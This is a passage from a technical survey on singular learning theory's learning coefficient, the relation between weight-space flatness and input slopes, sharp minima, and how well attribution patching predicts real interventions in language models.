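Another criticism, which Joar Skalse made in 2023, is that a preference for low λ doesn't explain why networks learn simple functions. A low λ means that a function is easy for a particular model to represent, so citing it nearly restates what needs explaining. Lau and colleagues agree, and give the example of the model w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function, f₂ is a random lookup table, and w is between 0 and 1. The identity function is simpler but has λ = ½, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so a preference for low λ favours the lookup table.

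They reply that this model is contrived, because its one weight only mixes two ready-made functions. In a neural network, the weights specify the computation itself, much as source code does. They think λ might therefore agree with more general notions of simplicity for neural networks, but leave this question for future work.

A simpler alternative to λ is to measure the volume of low-loss weights itself. λ describes how that volume scales as the loss tolerance approaches zero, but a real dataset has a fixed size. For example, the loss 0.0001w² has λ = ½ and w⁴ has λ = ¼, so w⁴ is less complex by this measure. But at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the low-loss interval for 0.0001w² is ten times as long as the one for w⁴, and it remains longer until the tolerance falls below 10⁻⁸. If the relevant tolerance for n examples is about 1/n, the ranking by λ becomes correct only after about 100 million examples.

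*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume of nearby weights whose predictions stay within a chosen KL divergence of the original network's. Because the method uses KL divergence, the trained weights do not need to be near a minimum of the loss. The paper reports a reasonable estimate from a small number of samples, whereas Langevin sampling needs many passes through the data to converge.

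Directly measured volumes depend on how the weights are parametrized, while the exponent λ does not. The practical estimator of λ depends partly on the parametrization, because it uses a finite temperature and a finite pull towards w*. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the exact local coefficient still requires a choice of neighbourhood, and that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it.

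### Estimates in larger language models

Researchers have since applied the theory to much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) relates λ to how far one can compress language models from the Pythia family. Most of its experiments use models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The experiments store the weights at lower precision, replace matrices with simpler ones, remove weights and add noise to them. A link between λ and compressibility is plausible because λ describes how many bits it takes to specify good weights.

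In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether a component's local geometry agrees with its effect on the output of Pythia-1B. They measured all 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs at the model's 154 training checkpoints. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested sequence, which the final model did correctly 59.5% of the time. They first identified a circuit of 26 components using interventions alone. Removing the activation directions that represent the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it at about 60%.

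Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its samples no longer described the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss. The researchers instead changed one component at a time, by amounts small enough to preserve the predictions.

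In this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. Correcting for fourth-order terms changed the estimate by a median of 0.032% at one representative setting. This weakens the case for λ over simpler measures, since its advantage is that it distinguishes losses such as w⁴ and w⁶. The estimate also didn't approach a limit, which a true learning coefficient should do. It depended on the inverse temperature times the squared radius of the region, and roughly quadrupled when this product increased tenfold, because each increase brought more directions of small curvature into the count.

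At the end of training, the estimates still gave a ranking of the 144 components similar to the ranking by the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

They also tracked the trace of each component's Fisher information. Its changes between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component, but most of this came from a trend shared by the whole model, since pairing each component's trace with the typical effect across all components gave 0.50. A simpler quantity, the curvature of the KL divergence as one scales a component's output up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removal and was specific to the component.

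Measures of single components did not capture the combined role of the eight heads in the first layer. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

One result favours the wider sampling that Ji and colleagues criticise. When samples were taken far from the trained weights, the estimate correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched bracket. None of the local measures tracked this ability. Ji and colleagues interpret the wider estimate as tracking a trend across the whole model, because it was a poor indicator of what individual components do.

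## Whether input curvature and weight-space geometry measure the same thing

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights without computing the network's slope with respect to its input, yet the outputs of trained networks often change slowly around their data. One explanation is that training settles in flat regions of the loss, and a network whose loss is flat with respect to its weights must also have a shallow slope with respect to its input. The mathematics supports part of this explanation, because it relates the input slope to the weight Hessian but not to the learning coefficient.

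### Trading a step in the input for a step in the weights

Almost every network begins by multiplying its input x by a weight matrix W, so it computes f(x) = g(Wx), where g is the rest of the network. Changing the input by a small step δ changes Wx by Wδ. Adding the matrix Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W while keeping x fixed changes Wx by the same amount, so the input to g is the same in both cases. This weight change has norm at most ‖W‖·‖δ‖/‖x‖.

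Let u be the gradient of g with respect to Wx. The chain rule gives the input slope as Wᵀu and the gradient with respect to W as uxᵀ. The slope has length at most ‖W‖·‖u‖, and the weight gradient has size exactly ‖u‖·‖x‖, so

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For the network that multiplies its two inputs, at the input (1, 2), ‖W‖ is 1.41, ‖x‖ is 2.24 and the weight gradient has size 3.54. The bound is 2.24, exactly the length of the slope.

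The inequality works in only one direction, so a shallow slope doesn't imply a small weight gradient. For example, the function c·(ax) with a = 0.01 and c = 1 has a slope of 0.01, but its derivative with respect to a is 1 at x = 1.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this inequality to connect the slope to flat minima. Suppose a network fits every training example perfectly under the loss ½(f − y)². The residuals are then zero, and the trace of the weight Hessian equals the average squared length of the weight gradient. It follows that

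average squared slope ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · trace of the weight Hessian

For a single logit, the left side is the geometric complexity. If the product network fits the single example (1, 2), the squared slope is 5 and the bound is 37.8. The bound is looser than before because the trace also includes the second layer's weights.

This result depends on both the perfect fit and the squared error. With cross-entropy, the weight Hessian contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, which goes to zero as the network becomes confident. A confident classifier's loss can therefore be nearly flat in the weights while its logits are steep in the input.

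### The transfer theorem

The same argument works at every layer. Dherin and colleagues treat the activations that enter a layer as that layer's input and add up the results. For a network with d inputs, k logits and l layers, they prove that

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_θ f‖² / (T₁² + … + T_l²)

T_i = √(1 + ‖h_i(x)‖²) / (√min(d, k) · ‖W_i‖ · ‖h_i′(x)‖)

where h_i(x) is the activation vector entering layer i, h_i′ is its Jacobian, and the 1 under the root comes from the layer's biases. They call T_i the transfer function of the layer. It is large when the layer receives large activations, has small weights, and sits above layers that don't amplify the input much.

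For the product network at (1, 2), with biases set to zero, T₁² is 3 and T₂² is 9.2. The squared weight gradient is 98, which gives a bound of 8.0 on the squared slope, whose actual value is 5. This bound is a weighted average of the separate bounds from the two layers, 5 and 9, so it is never tighter than the better of them. Its advantage is that it contains the gradient over all the weights, which is the quantity that training affects.

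The theorem holds at any setting of the weights, but a pressure towards small weight gradients may not lower the slope if the sum of squared transfer functions shrinks at least as fast as the squared weight gradient.

Dherin and colleagues' argument also requires gradient descent to keep the weight gradient small. Its finite steps approximately penalise the squared gradient of the loss. Expanding this penalty gives the squared gradients of the logits, each weighted by its squared residual, plus terms that measure how closely the gradients of different examples and different logits align. If those alignment terms are strongly negative, the penalty can be small while the logits' gradients are large. Because of the residual weights, the penalty on the logits' gradients also weakens as the network fits its data.

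### Step sizes that exclude steep functions

Ma and Ying bound the weight gradient using a stability condition. Near a minimum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along an eigenvector of the weight Hessian by 1 − ημ, where μ is the eigenvalue. The displacement stays bounded only if μ ≤ 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is above 20.

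Random batches make stability harder, since each batch has its own Hessian. Ma and Ying define a minimum as stable to order k if the k-th moments of the distance stay bounded under the linearised updates. At such a minimum, with batch size B, the 2k-th power of any one weight's gradient, averaged over the training examples, is at most 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ. Combining this with the slope inequality for k = 1 gives

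root-mean-square slope ≤ (‖W‖ / smallest ‖x‖) · √(2w/η)

where w is the number of weights. The batch size drops out at this order and enters only from the second order upwards.

With ten million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the square root is about 14,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict a real network's slope. Ma and Ying note that the dependence on w becomes negligible for large k. But a large k requires the much stronger assumption that very high moments are stable.

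The result extends from training points to test points if the weight gradient doesn't grow too fast near the solution and most test inputs lie close to a training input. The second condition is reasonable only if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the size of the bound. They trained many fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate or the batch size, and measured each solution's root-mean-square gradient with respect to the weights and with respect to the inputs. The two gradients were strongly correlated, and both were small after training with large learning rates and small batches. However, the learning rate and batch size could affect each gradient separately, so the correlation doesn't prove that the weight gradient controls the input gradient.

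The first layer's norm may leave a gap in the argument, because the bound on the squared slope grows with it. In Ma and Ying's fully connected network, the norm rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 iterations, which multiplies the bound by almost five. Most of the growth came in the first 10,000 iterations, after which the norm levelled off. Ma and Ying explain this by a balance between neighbouring layers that small gradient steps approximately preserve in ReLU networks.

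### Flat minima in many dimensions

A limit on the average slope at the training points does little to constrain the function elsewhere. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) worked out what flatness does and doesn't control in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared-error loss.

Recall that the weight-decay cost of such a network is the sum of its slope jumps |aᵢ|. Liang and colleagues prove that a flat minimum limits a similar sum, in which each crease has its own weight gᵢ:

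Σ |aᵢ| gᵢ ≤ μ/2 − ½ + (R + 1)·√(2 · training loss)

Here μ is the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian and R is the radius of a ball containing the data. At zero loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the right side is at most 9.5. The inequality limits how much the function bends, so it goes beyond a bound on the slope.

The weight gᵢ depends on how many training points lie on the active side of the crease and how far they are from it. For data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a crease at distance t from the centre has a weight of about (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, this is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. In ten dimensions, a unit whose crease is near the edge of the ball can therefore have a very large slope jump without making the minimum sharp.

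A flat loss thus doesn't rule out narrow spikes, and neither does a small average squared slope when there are many inputs. A small sum of slope jumps, which weight decay favours, does rule them out.

The difference affects how much data a network needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap between training and test error for networks with a small weight-decay penalty falls like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. For flat minima, Liang and colleagues prove that the worst-case gap falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. Halving that gap takes at least 45 times as many examples with ten inputs and about 46,000 times as many with 30.

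They tested this on noisy samples of a linear function with one to five inputs. At five inputs, the error of networks trained with a learning rate of 0.2 and no weight decay fell only as n^(−0.1). With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, it fell faster than n^(−0.5). Both settings differ between the two groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

In a separate run with ten inputs, 512 examples and a learning rate of 0.9, each hidden unit was active on at most 10% of the examples after training but kept large weights. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering". This pattern matches the construction in their proof, where units near the edge of the data each respond to very few points. The theory covers only two-layer networks and evenly spread data, and real images are far from evenly spread.

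### A test on explanations

Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed training with a learning rate just below the value at which training diverges, to keep a network's slopes stable when someone alters an image to distort an explanation based on them. They argue that a larger learning rate produces flatter minima in the weights, which lowers the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

Their proposition makes three assumptions:

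- Training is close to convergence and linearly stable.
- The loss is twice differentiable.
- A sum over layers, almost identical to Dherin and colleagues' sum of squared transfer functions, does not fall as the learning rate rises.

They checked the third assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where the sum rose with the learning rate.

On Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet photographs, the attack changed the direction of a ResNet50's slope by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 2 (about 36 degrees) after ordinary training, and by 0.10 (about 6 degrees) after training with the high learning rate. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. For a vision transformer, the change in direction fell from 0.11 to 0.07, but only when the final layer had a learning rate ten times smaller than the rest.

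Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat minima directly, reduced the ResNet50's value only to 0.30. If flatness in the weights were the only cause of the reduction, we would expect this method to lower the value at least as much as a high learning rate does. But the results vary widely between images, and each method had its own tuned settings.

The curvature in this work is that of the negative log-probability, so it includes a term that depends on both slope and confidence. The derivation drops the term containing the logits' Hessians, on the grounds that a trained network is nearly certain of its top class. The result therefore supports a link between flat minima and shallow slopes, but it does not show that flat minima make the logits curve less.

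The benefit also disappeared for explanations that use a transformer's attention weights. A high learning rate concentrates attention on fewer tokens, which makes the attention pattern easier to disturb. Replacing the softmax inside attention with an unnormalised alternative restored the benefit.

### Where the learning coefficient parts from the slope

These results all concern the weight Hessian or the weight gradient. The learning coefficient λ, the exponent that describes how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold approaches its minimum, behaves differently even in models with one or two weights.

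Suppose f(x) = abx, the inputs are +1 or −1, and the correct function is sx. The loss is ½(ab − s)², and its Hessian at a minimum has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b². This is at least 2|ab| = 2|s|, with equality when |a| = |b|. A steep function therefore can't have a flat minimum in this model. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only on slopes up to 1/η, so it can settle on a slope of 100 only if the learning rate is at most 0.01.

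The learning coefficient λ doesn't change with the slope s. For any nonzero s, the best weights form a smooth curve ab = s and the loss rises quadratically away from it, so λ is ½ whether s is 0.1 or 100.

Two models can also have different learning coefficients λ when they compute the same function. The models ax and a³x both compute the zero function at a = 0, with zero slope and zero curvature at every input. Near a = 0, their losses are ½a² and ½a⁶, so λ is ½ for the first and ⅙ for the second.

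The models ax and a³x are different architectures, and λ is meant for comparing solutions within one, but the same thing happens inside a single squaring unit like those in the product network. The unit b·(ax)² computes zero if either its outgoing weight b or its incoming weight a is zero. The loss is ½a⁴b², which is quadratic in b near (a, b) = (1, 0) and quartic in a near (0, 1).

| Model | Weights | Slope at every input | Top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian | λ |
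|---|---|---|---|---|
| abx | a = b = √0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| abx | a = b = 10 | 100 | 200 | 1/2 |
| ax | a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a³x | a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| b(ax)² | a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b(ax)² | a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

No measurement of the input-output function can distinguish the last four rows, because the function is identical in all of them. The rows differ in the functions that nearby weights compute. In the fifth row, a small change to b changes the output in proportion to the change, while in the last row, a small change to a changes the output only in proportion to the square of the change. This information is needed to work out how a solution could have come about or how easily training would leave it, but not to predict how the network will respond to a new input.

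In practice, the two kinds of measurement may still be correlated. Higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the average slope in ResNet18 experiments by Dherin and colleagues, and lowered the estimated λ in ResNet18 experiments by Lau and colleagues. A shared cause could explain this, as could the estimator, which gives less than ½ for a direction in which the loss hardly curves. For the model abx with balanced weights, 50,000 examples and a pull of strength 1 towards the trained weights, the estimator would return about 0.50 at a slope of 100 and about 0.40 at a slope of 0.0001. Estimates of λ can therefore fall with the slope while the exact coefficient stays fixed.

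### Sharp minima that generalise

Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, as measured by the weight Hessian, without changing the network's function. Its input curvature therefore stays the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* used this rescaling in 2017 to challenge the popular hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent finds flat minima and that flat minima generalise.

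This argument shows that a sharp minimum doesn't imply a steep function, but it leaves the inference from a flat minimum to a shallow function mostly intact. In the model abx, rescaling can raise the top eigenvalue without limit but can't lower it below 2|s|. The first-layer inequality also still holds, because doubling W and halving the next layer's weights doubles ‖W‖ and halves the gradient with respect to W, leaving their product unchanged. Ma and Ying accept that good generalisation doesn't require flatness, but argue that flatness could still be sufficient for it.

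Later work used measures of sharpness that layer rescaling doesn't affect. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several of them on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on large pre-trained models fine-tuned for new tasks. In multiple cases, sharper minima were correlated with better performance on data unlike the training set.

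*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* suggests why a good solution might have to be sharp. It trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, increasing the inner circle's radius from zero to 90% of the outer circle's, and repeated this with 100 random initialisations. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but both measures of sharpness rose as the gap between the circles narrowed.

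The paper presents this as evidence that sharpness reflects the function being learned and need not indicate memorisation. The result also fits the link between weights and slopes. If the logit has to change by 10 between the circles, its average slope across the gap is 20 when the inner radius is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. A narrower gap requires a steeper function, and the minimum gets sharper, as the inequality suggests it would. The experiment therefore supports a connection between the two geometries, though it is evidence against using flatness as a sign of good generalisation.

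The results on photographs are harder to interpret. The paper compared ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, using ten matched random seeds. Each training accuracy in the table is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalisation gap. For both sharpness measures, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
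|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Both | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The sharpest networks generalised best, but they had also fitted the training set less completely. Confidence flattens the loss, so the network without regularisation may look flat mainly because it is overconfident. Sharpness-aware minimization alone roughly doubled or tripled the sharpness at equal training accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy can still differ in confidence. Comparing the networks at matched training loss, or using the logits' slopes alongside the loss, would help separate confidence from the shape of the function.

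### Directions in which the loss stays flat

The weights can move along a flat direction in weight space without raising the loss much, but the function can still change. In *Depth 4*, a blog post from February 2026, Liu trained networks of width 20 to fit x² or sin(5x) on the interval from −1 to 1, then moved the weights slightly along each eigenvector of the weight Hessian and plotted the change in output. The most rapidly oscillating changes came from eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero, and the networks with three layers had more of them than those with two.

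At a perfect fit under squared error, the second derivative of the loss along a weight direction is the average squared change in the output. Suppose moving along a direction adds the ripple 0.001·sin(100x) to the output. The output changes by at most 0.001, so the loss hardly rises, but the slope with respect to x changes by up to 0.1 and the second derivative by up to 10. The input Hessian can therefore vary most along weight directions in which the loss has little curvature. Liu's evidence is informal and covers two functions of one input. Some of the eigenvalues he found are negative, so the networks weren't exactly at a minimum.

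A related debate on AI alignment forums is about whether flat basins favour networks with fewer features. The argument that they do is simplest for the last layer. If f = Σ cᵢhᵢ(x), where the hᵢ are hidden activations, the Hessian of the squared-error loss with respect to the outgoing weights is the average of hhᵀ over the data. Its rank is the number of linearly independent activations. Duplicate or unused units add flat directions, so a network that solves the task with fewer independent features should occupy a broader basin.

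But the number of independent features doesn't determine how much the function bends. The single feature sin(100x) gives one curved direction in weight space and a function that oscillates rapidly, while the features 1, x and x² give three curved directions and a smooth parabola. The size of the features also matters, because multiplying an activation by ten multiplies its entry in the Hessian by a hundred. The argument therefore supports a connection between flat basins and the number of features a network uses, but provides little evidence about input slope or curvature.

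### Memorisation seen from both sides

A memorised training example can look sharp in input space and flat in weight space. Suppose one hidden unit is active on only one of 50,000 training images, with an activation of 1, and corrects the output there. The unit adds a crease near this image, and the slope may change a lot across it. But the second derivative of the average loss with respect to the unit's outgoing weight is only 1²/50,000, or 0.00002, because the other 49,999 images don't depend on that weight. If the unit had an activation of 1 on every image, the second derivative would be 1.

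This is another case of neural shattering, at the scale of a single example. It suggests that much of what a network has memorised should lie in weight directions with low average curvature, even though Garg and colleagues use high input curvature to look for memorised images.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) studies memorisation in language models using the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. It compares text from an unmodified model with text from several edited versions, one of which uses K-FAC, a standard approximation to the weight Hessian. In its samples, the unmodified model answers a prompt about having a window into history with a polished slogan about historical records. The K-FAC version continues with a different, fluent question, and another method's version repeats the word "measure". When continuing a regular sequence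 of numbers, the K-FAC version matches the unmodified model for six numbers, then writes 019 instead of 018. These samples illustrate how an edit based on weight curvature can disturb recited text and leave the model fluent, but there are too few to establish how often this happens.

The two approaches also have different practical uses, since an input curvature score ranks training examples and an edit in weight space changes what the model can reproduce. Both have trouble with individual examples. Sule and colleagues' curvature score failed for single images, and they leave open whether curvature contributes most to the effect of removing an image from the training set. In weight space, many memorised examples can share the same directions of low curvature, which makes it difficult to remove one and keep the rest.

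### Measuring both on the same checkpoints

Ma and Ying compare weight gradients with input gradients, which comes close to the experiment that would settle the empirical question. That experiment would also measure the learning coefficient and the bending of the logits on the same saved networks.

Someone running this experiment would record five quantities at each checkpoint: the average squared slope of the differences between logits, their normalised input curvature, the norm of the first layer, the trace of the weight Hessian and the estimated λ. Measuring the slope and input curvature on held-out images would avoid counting a network as flat when it is flat only around its training points. Comparing checkpoints at equal training loss would reduce the effect of differences in the networks' confidence.

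The choice of networks matters as much as the measurements. Existing studies vary the learning rate, which changes all the measured quantities at once. A better design would also include networks that differ only in random seed, and networks trained with a direct penalty on the input slope. If the penalty lowered the slope without changing λ, the two would be separable in practice as well as in the toy models. If λ also fell, and still predicted the slope after accounting for the weight Hessian and the first layer's norm, the current theorems would not explain the connection.

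Rescaling the layers of a trained ReLU network without changing its function would test these measurements. The slope would stay the same while the weight Hessian changed, and any change in the estimated λ would show how much the estimate depends on the parameterization. Pythia's public checkpoints would be a natural place to extend the experiment to language models, since Ji and colleagues have already measured weight-space geometry there at 154 points in training.

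## How far local derivatives predict real changes in language models

The slope and Hessian describe how a network behaves near one input, but the changes people study in language models are rarely small. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own embedding vector, and no token's embedding lies a tenth of the way from "very" to "in". If two embeddings have equal length and are perpendicular, replacing one with the other moves the input by about 1.4 times that length. Researchers disagree about whether derivatives at one point help predict the effect of changes this large.

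### When a second-order estimate helps

Let a be a vector of activations and M(a) a score that depends on it, such as the lead of one answer's logit over another's. If the activations change by δ, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = slope·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance from a along the path, the remainder has size at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Doubling the step doubles the first term, quadruples the second and multiplies this bound by eight.

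Adding the second-order term improves on the first-order estimate only if it moves the estimate toward the true value and is less than twice the size of the first-order error. The function 1 − e^(−t) has slope 1 and second derivative −1 at t = 0. For a step of 1, the true change is 0.63, the first-order estimate is 1 and the second-order estimate is 0.5. For a step of 3, the true change is 0.95, but the estimates are 3 and −1.5. The second-order estimate is more accurate only for steps up to about 2.6.

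### A slope in place of an intervention

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses derivatives to approximate the result of an experiment called activation patching. In that experiment, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, such as one that asks which country Barcelona is in and one that asks the same about Beijing. They then rerun the first prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and record the change in M.

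Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. Attribution patching instead estimates each component's effect by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the slope of M with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

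*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compares attribution patching's estimates with real interventions on the connections between components of a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, from which Syed and colleagues conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a weak correlation is enough to flatten a fitted line. With a correlation of 0.52 (√0.27), ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.53 when both sets of scores have almost the same spread. The outliers are better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually towards its new value in these cases, the score rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as 1 − e^(−t) does.

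Despite these errors, on average over three tasks, the estimates were better than a method based on real interventions at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Finding a circuit requires only that important connections score higher than unimportant ones.

The ranking can also fail. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects in the model π0.5 (r = 0.089). It also found that for changes to a direction of movement, the estimate was large and positive but the real effect was negative.

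There is little evidence that estimates are worst in early layers, though one might expect this because more nonlinear layers follow them. In π0.5, for changes other than direction, the estimates tracked the real effects reasonably well in early layers and fell increasingly short of them in later ones. Nanda conjectured that estimates would be worse for large components, such as whole layers, because replacing them makes a larger change.

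### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but receive a low estimate. Missing these components is more harmful than a false alarm, because a researcher can catch false alarms by running the real intervention on the components with the highest estimates.

Saturated attention is one reason local derivatives can fail to predict real changes in language models. An attention head uses a softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. When only one token's score varies, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score relative to the other tokens' scores. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If an intervention lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the fall predicted from the slope is 0.02. Including the second derivative raises the prediction only to 0.10. Adding further derivatives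 would not make the prediction converge to the true value, because the step of 8 exceeds the Taylor series' radius of convergence at this point, which is 6.8.

Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all attention heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause of missed components is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the slope slightly overstates the indirect effect, as −1.0, the estimated total is zero and the component disappears from the ranking. Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through one layer to zero, recompute all the estimates, repeat this for every layer and average the absolute values. The direct effect becomes visible in the runs that block the indirect path.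 This helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts.

The combined method, AtP*, found the most important components in Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights with fewer model runs than any alternative tested. In the example plotted for attention, most of the gain came from recomputing the attention weights. The evidence for cancellation is more mixed. Of the three worst misses among neurons that the second remedy corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between two indirect paths.

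### Second derivatives and slopes along a path

AtP* corrects for one nonlinearity that the analyst knows about. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network after the component. They found that the second derivative of the output score with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

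They therefore add the second-order term ½δᵀHδ for the whole network, where δ is the change and H is the Hessian, and compute it with a Hessian-vector product. For large changes, they split δ into K equal steps and recompute the second-order approximation at the start of each, which reduces the error bound by a factor of K². Another option, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points along the path and should remove the error if it uses enough points.

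The table gives errors, as a percentage of the range of real effects, for the five components with the largest real effects. The methods in the last two columns each use ten backward passes per component. In the name task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Average of ten slopes |
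|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too expensive |

A single second-order step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang compared. The exception was Pythia-410M on the name task, where the step more than doubled the error. In their text, Zhang and Wang report reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads, but the reduction was that large in only one of the 14 combinations.

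On factual prompts, five second-order steps and ten slopes give nearly the same error for Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that both have converged to the same wrong value. Either the score changes abruptly over a stretch of the path so short that both methods miss it, or the estimates differ from the effects of the real interventions for a reason other than curvature, such as numerical precision.

The second derivative can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and distrust the estimate when the ratio is high. In the saturated attention head above, the ratio is about 4, so the check would flag the estimate even though the second-order term can't correct it. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components,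 and only 36% of those had errors that large.

In the newest comparison, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) correct the estimates without second derivatives. They observed that the errors for many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They run the real intervention on a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining real interventions on the components with the largest estimates.

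On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In two Qwen models, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in the average effects of attention heads on factual completion by 75% to 79%. Attribution patching therefore has a large systematic error on these tasks, and a few interventions can measure it more directly than a Hessian.

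### Plateaus and sudden changes

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. They moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for the other in 50 equal steps, and measured how far the final layer's activations had moved at each step.

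Janiak and colleagues gradually moved the residual stream activation from one prompt's value to another's. When the prompts had different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly and levelled off. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, from a nearly linear change in untrained models. They conclude that training divides the residual stream into stable regions with narrow boundaries.

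These stable regions seem to be far larger than the polytopes of a piecewise linear network. A path between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units changed sign. Stable regions are a candidate for interpretability researchers who want to combine polytopes into larger, meaningful groups, although the evidence for the regions' size is indirect.

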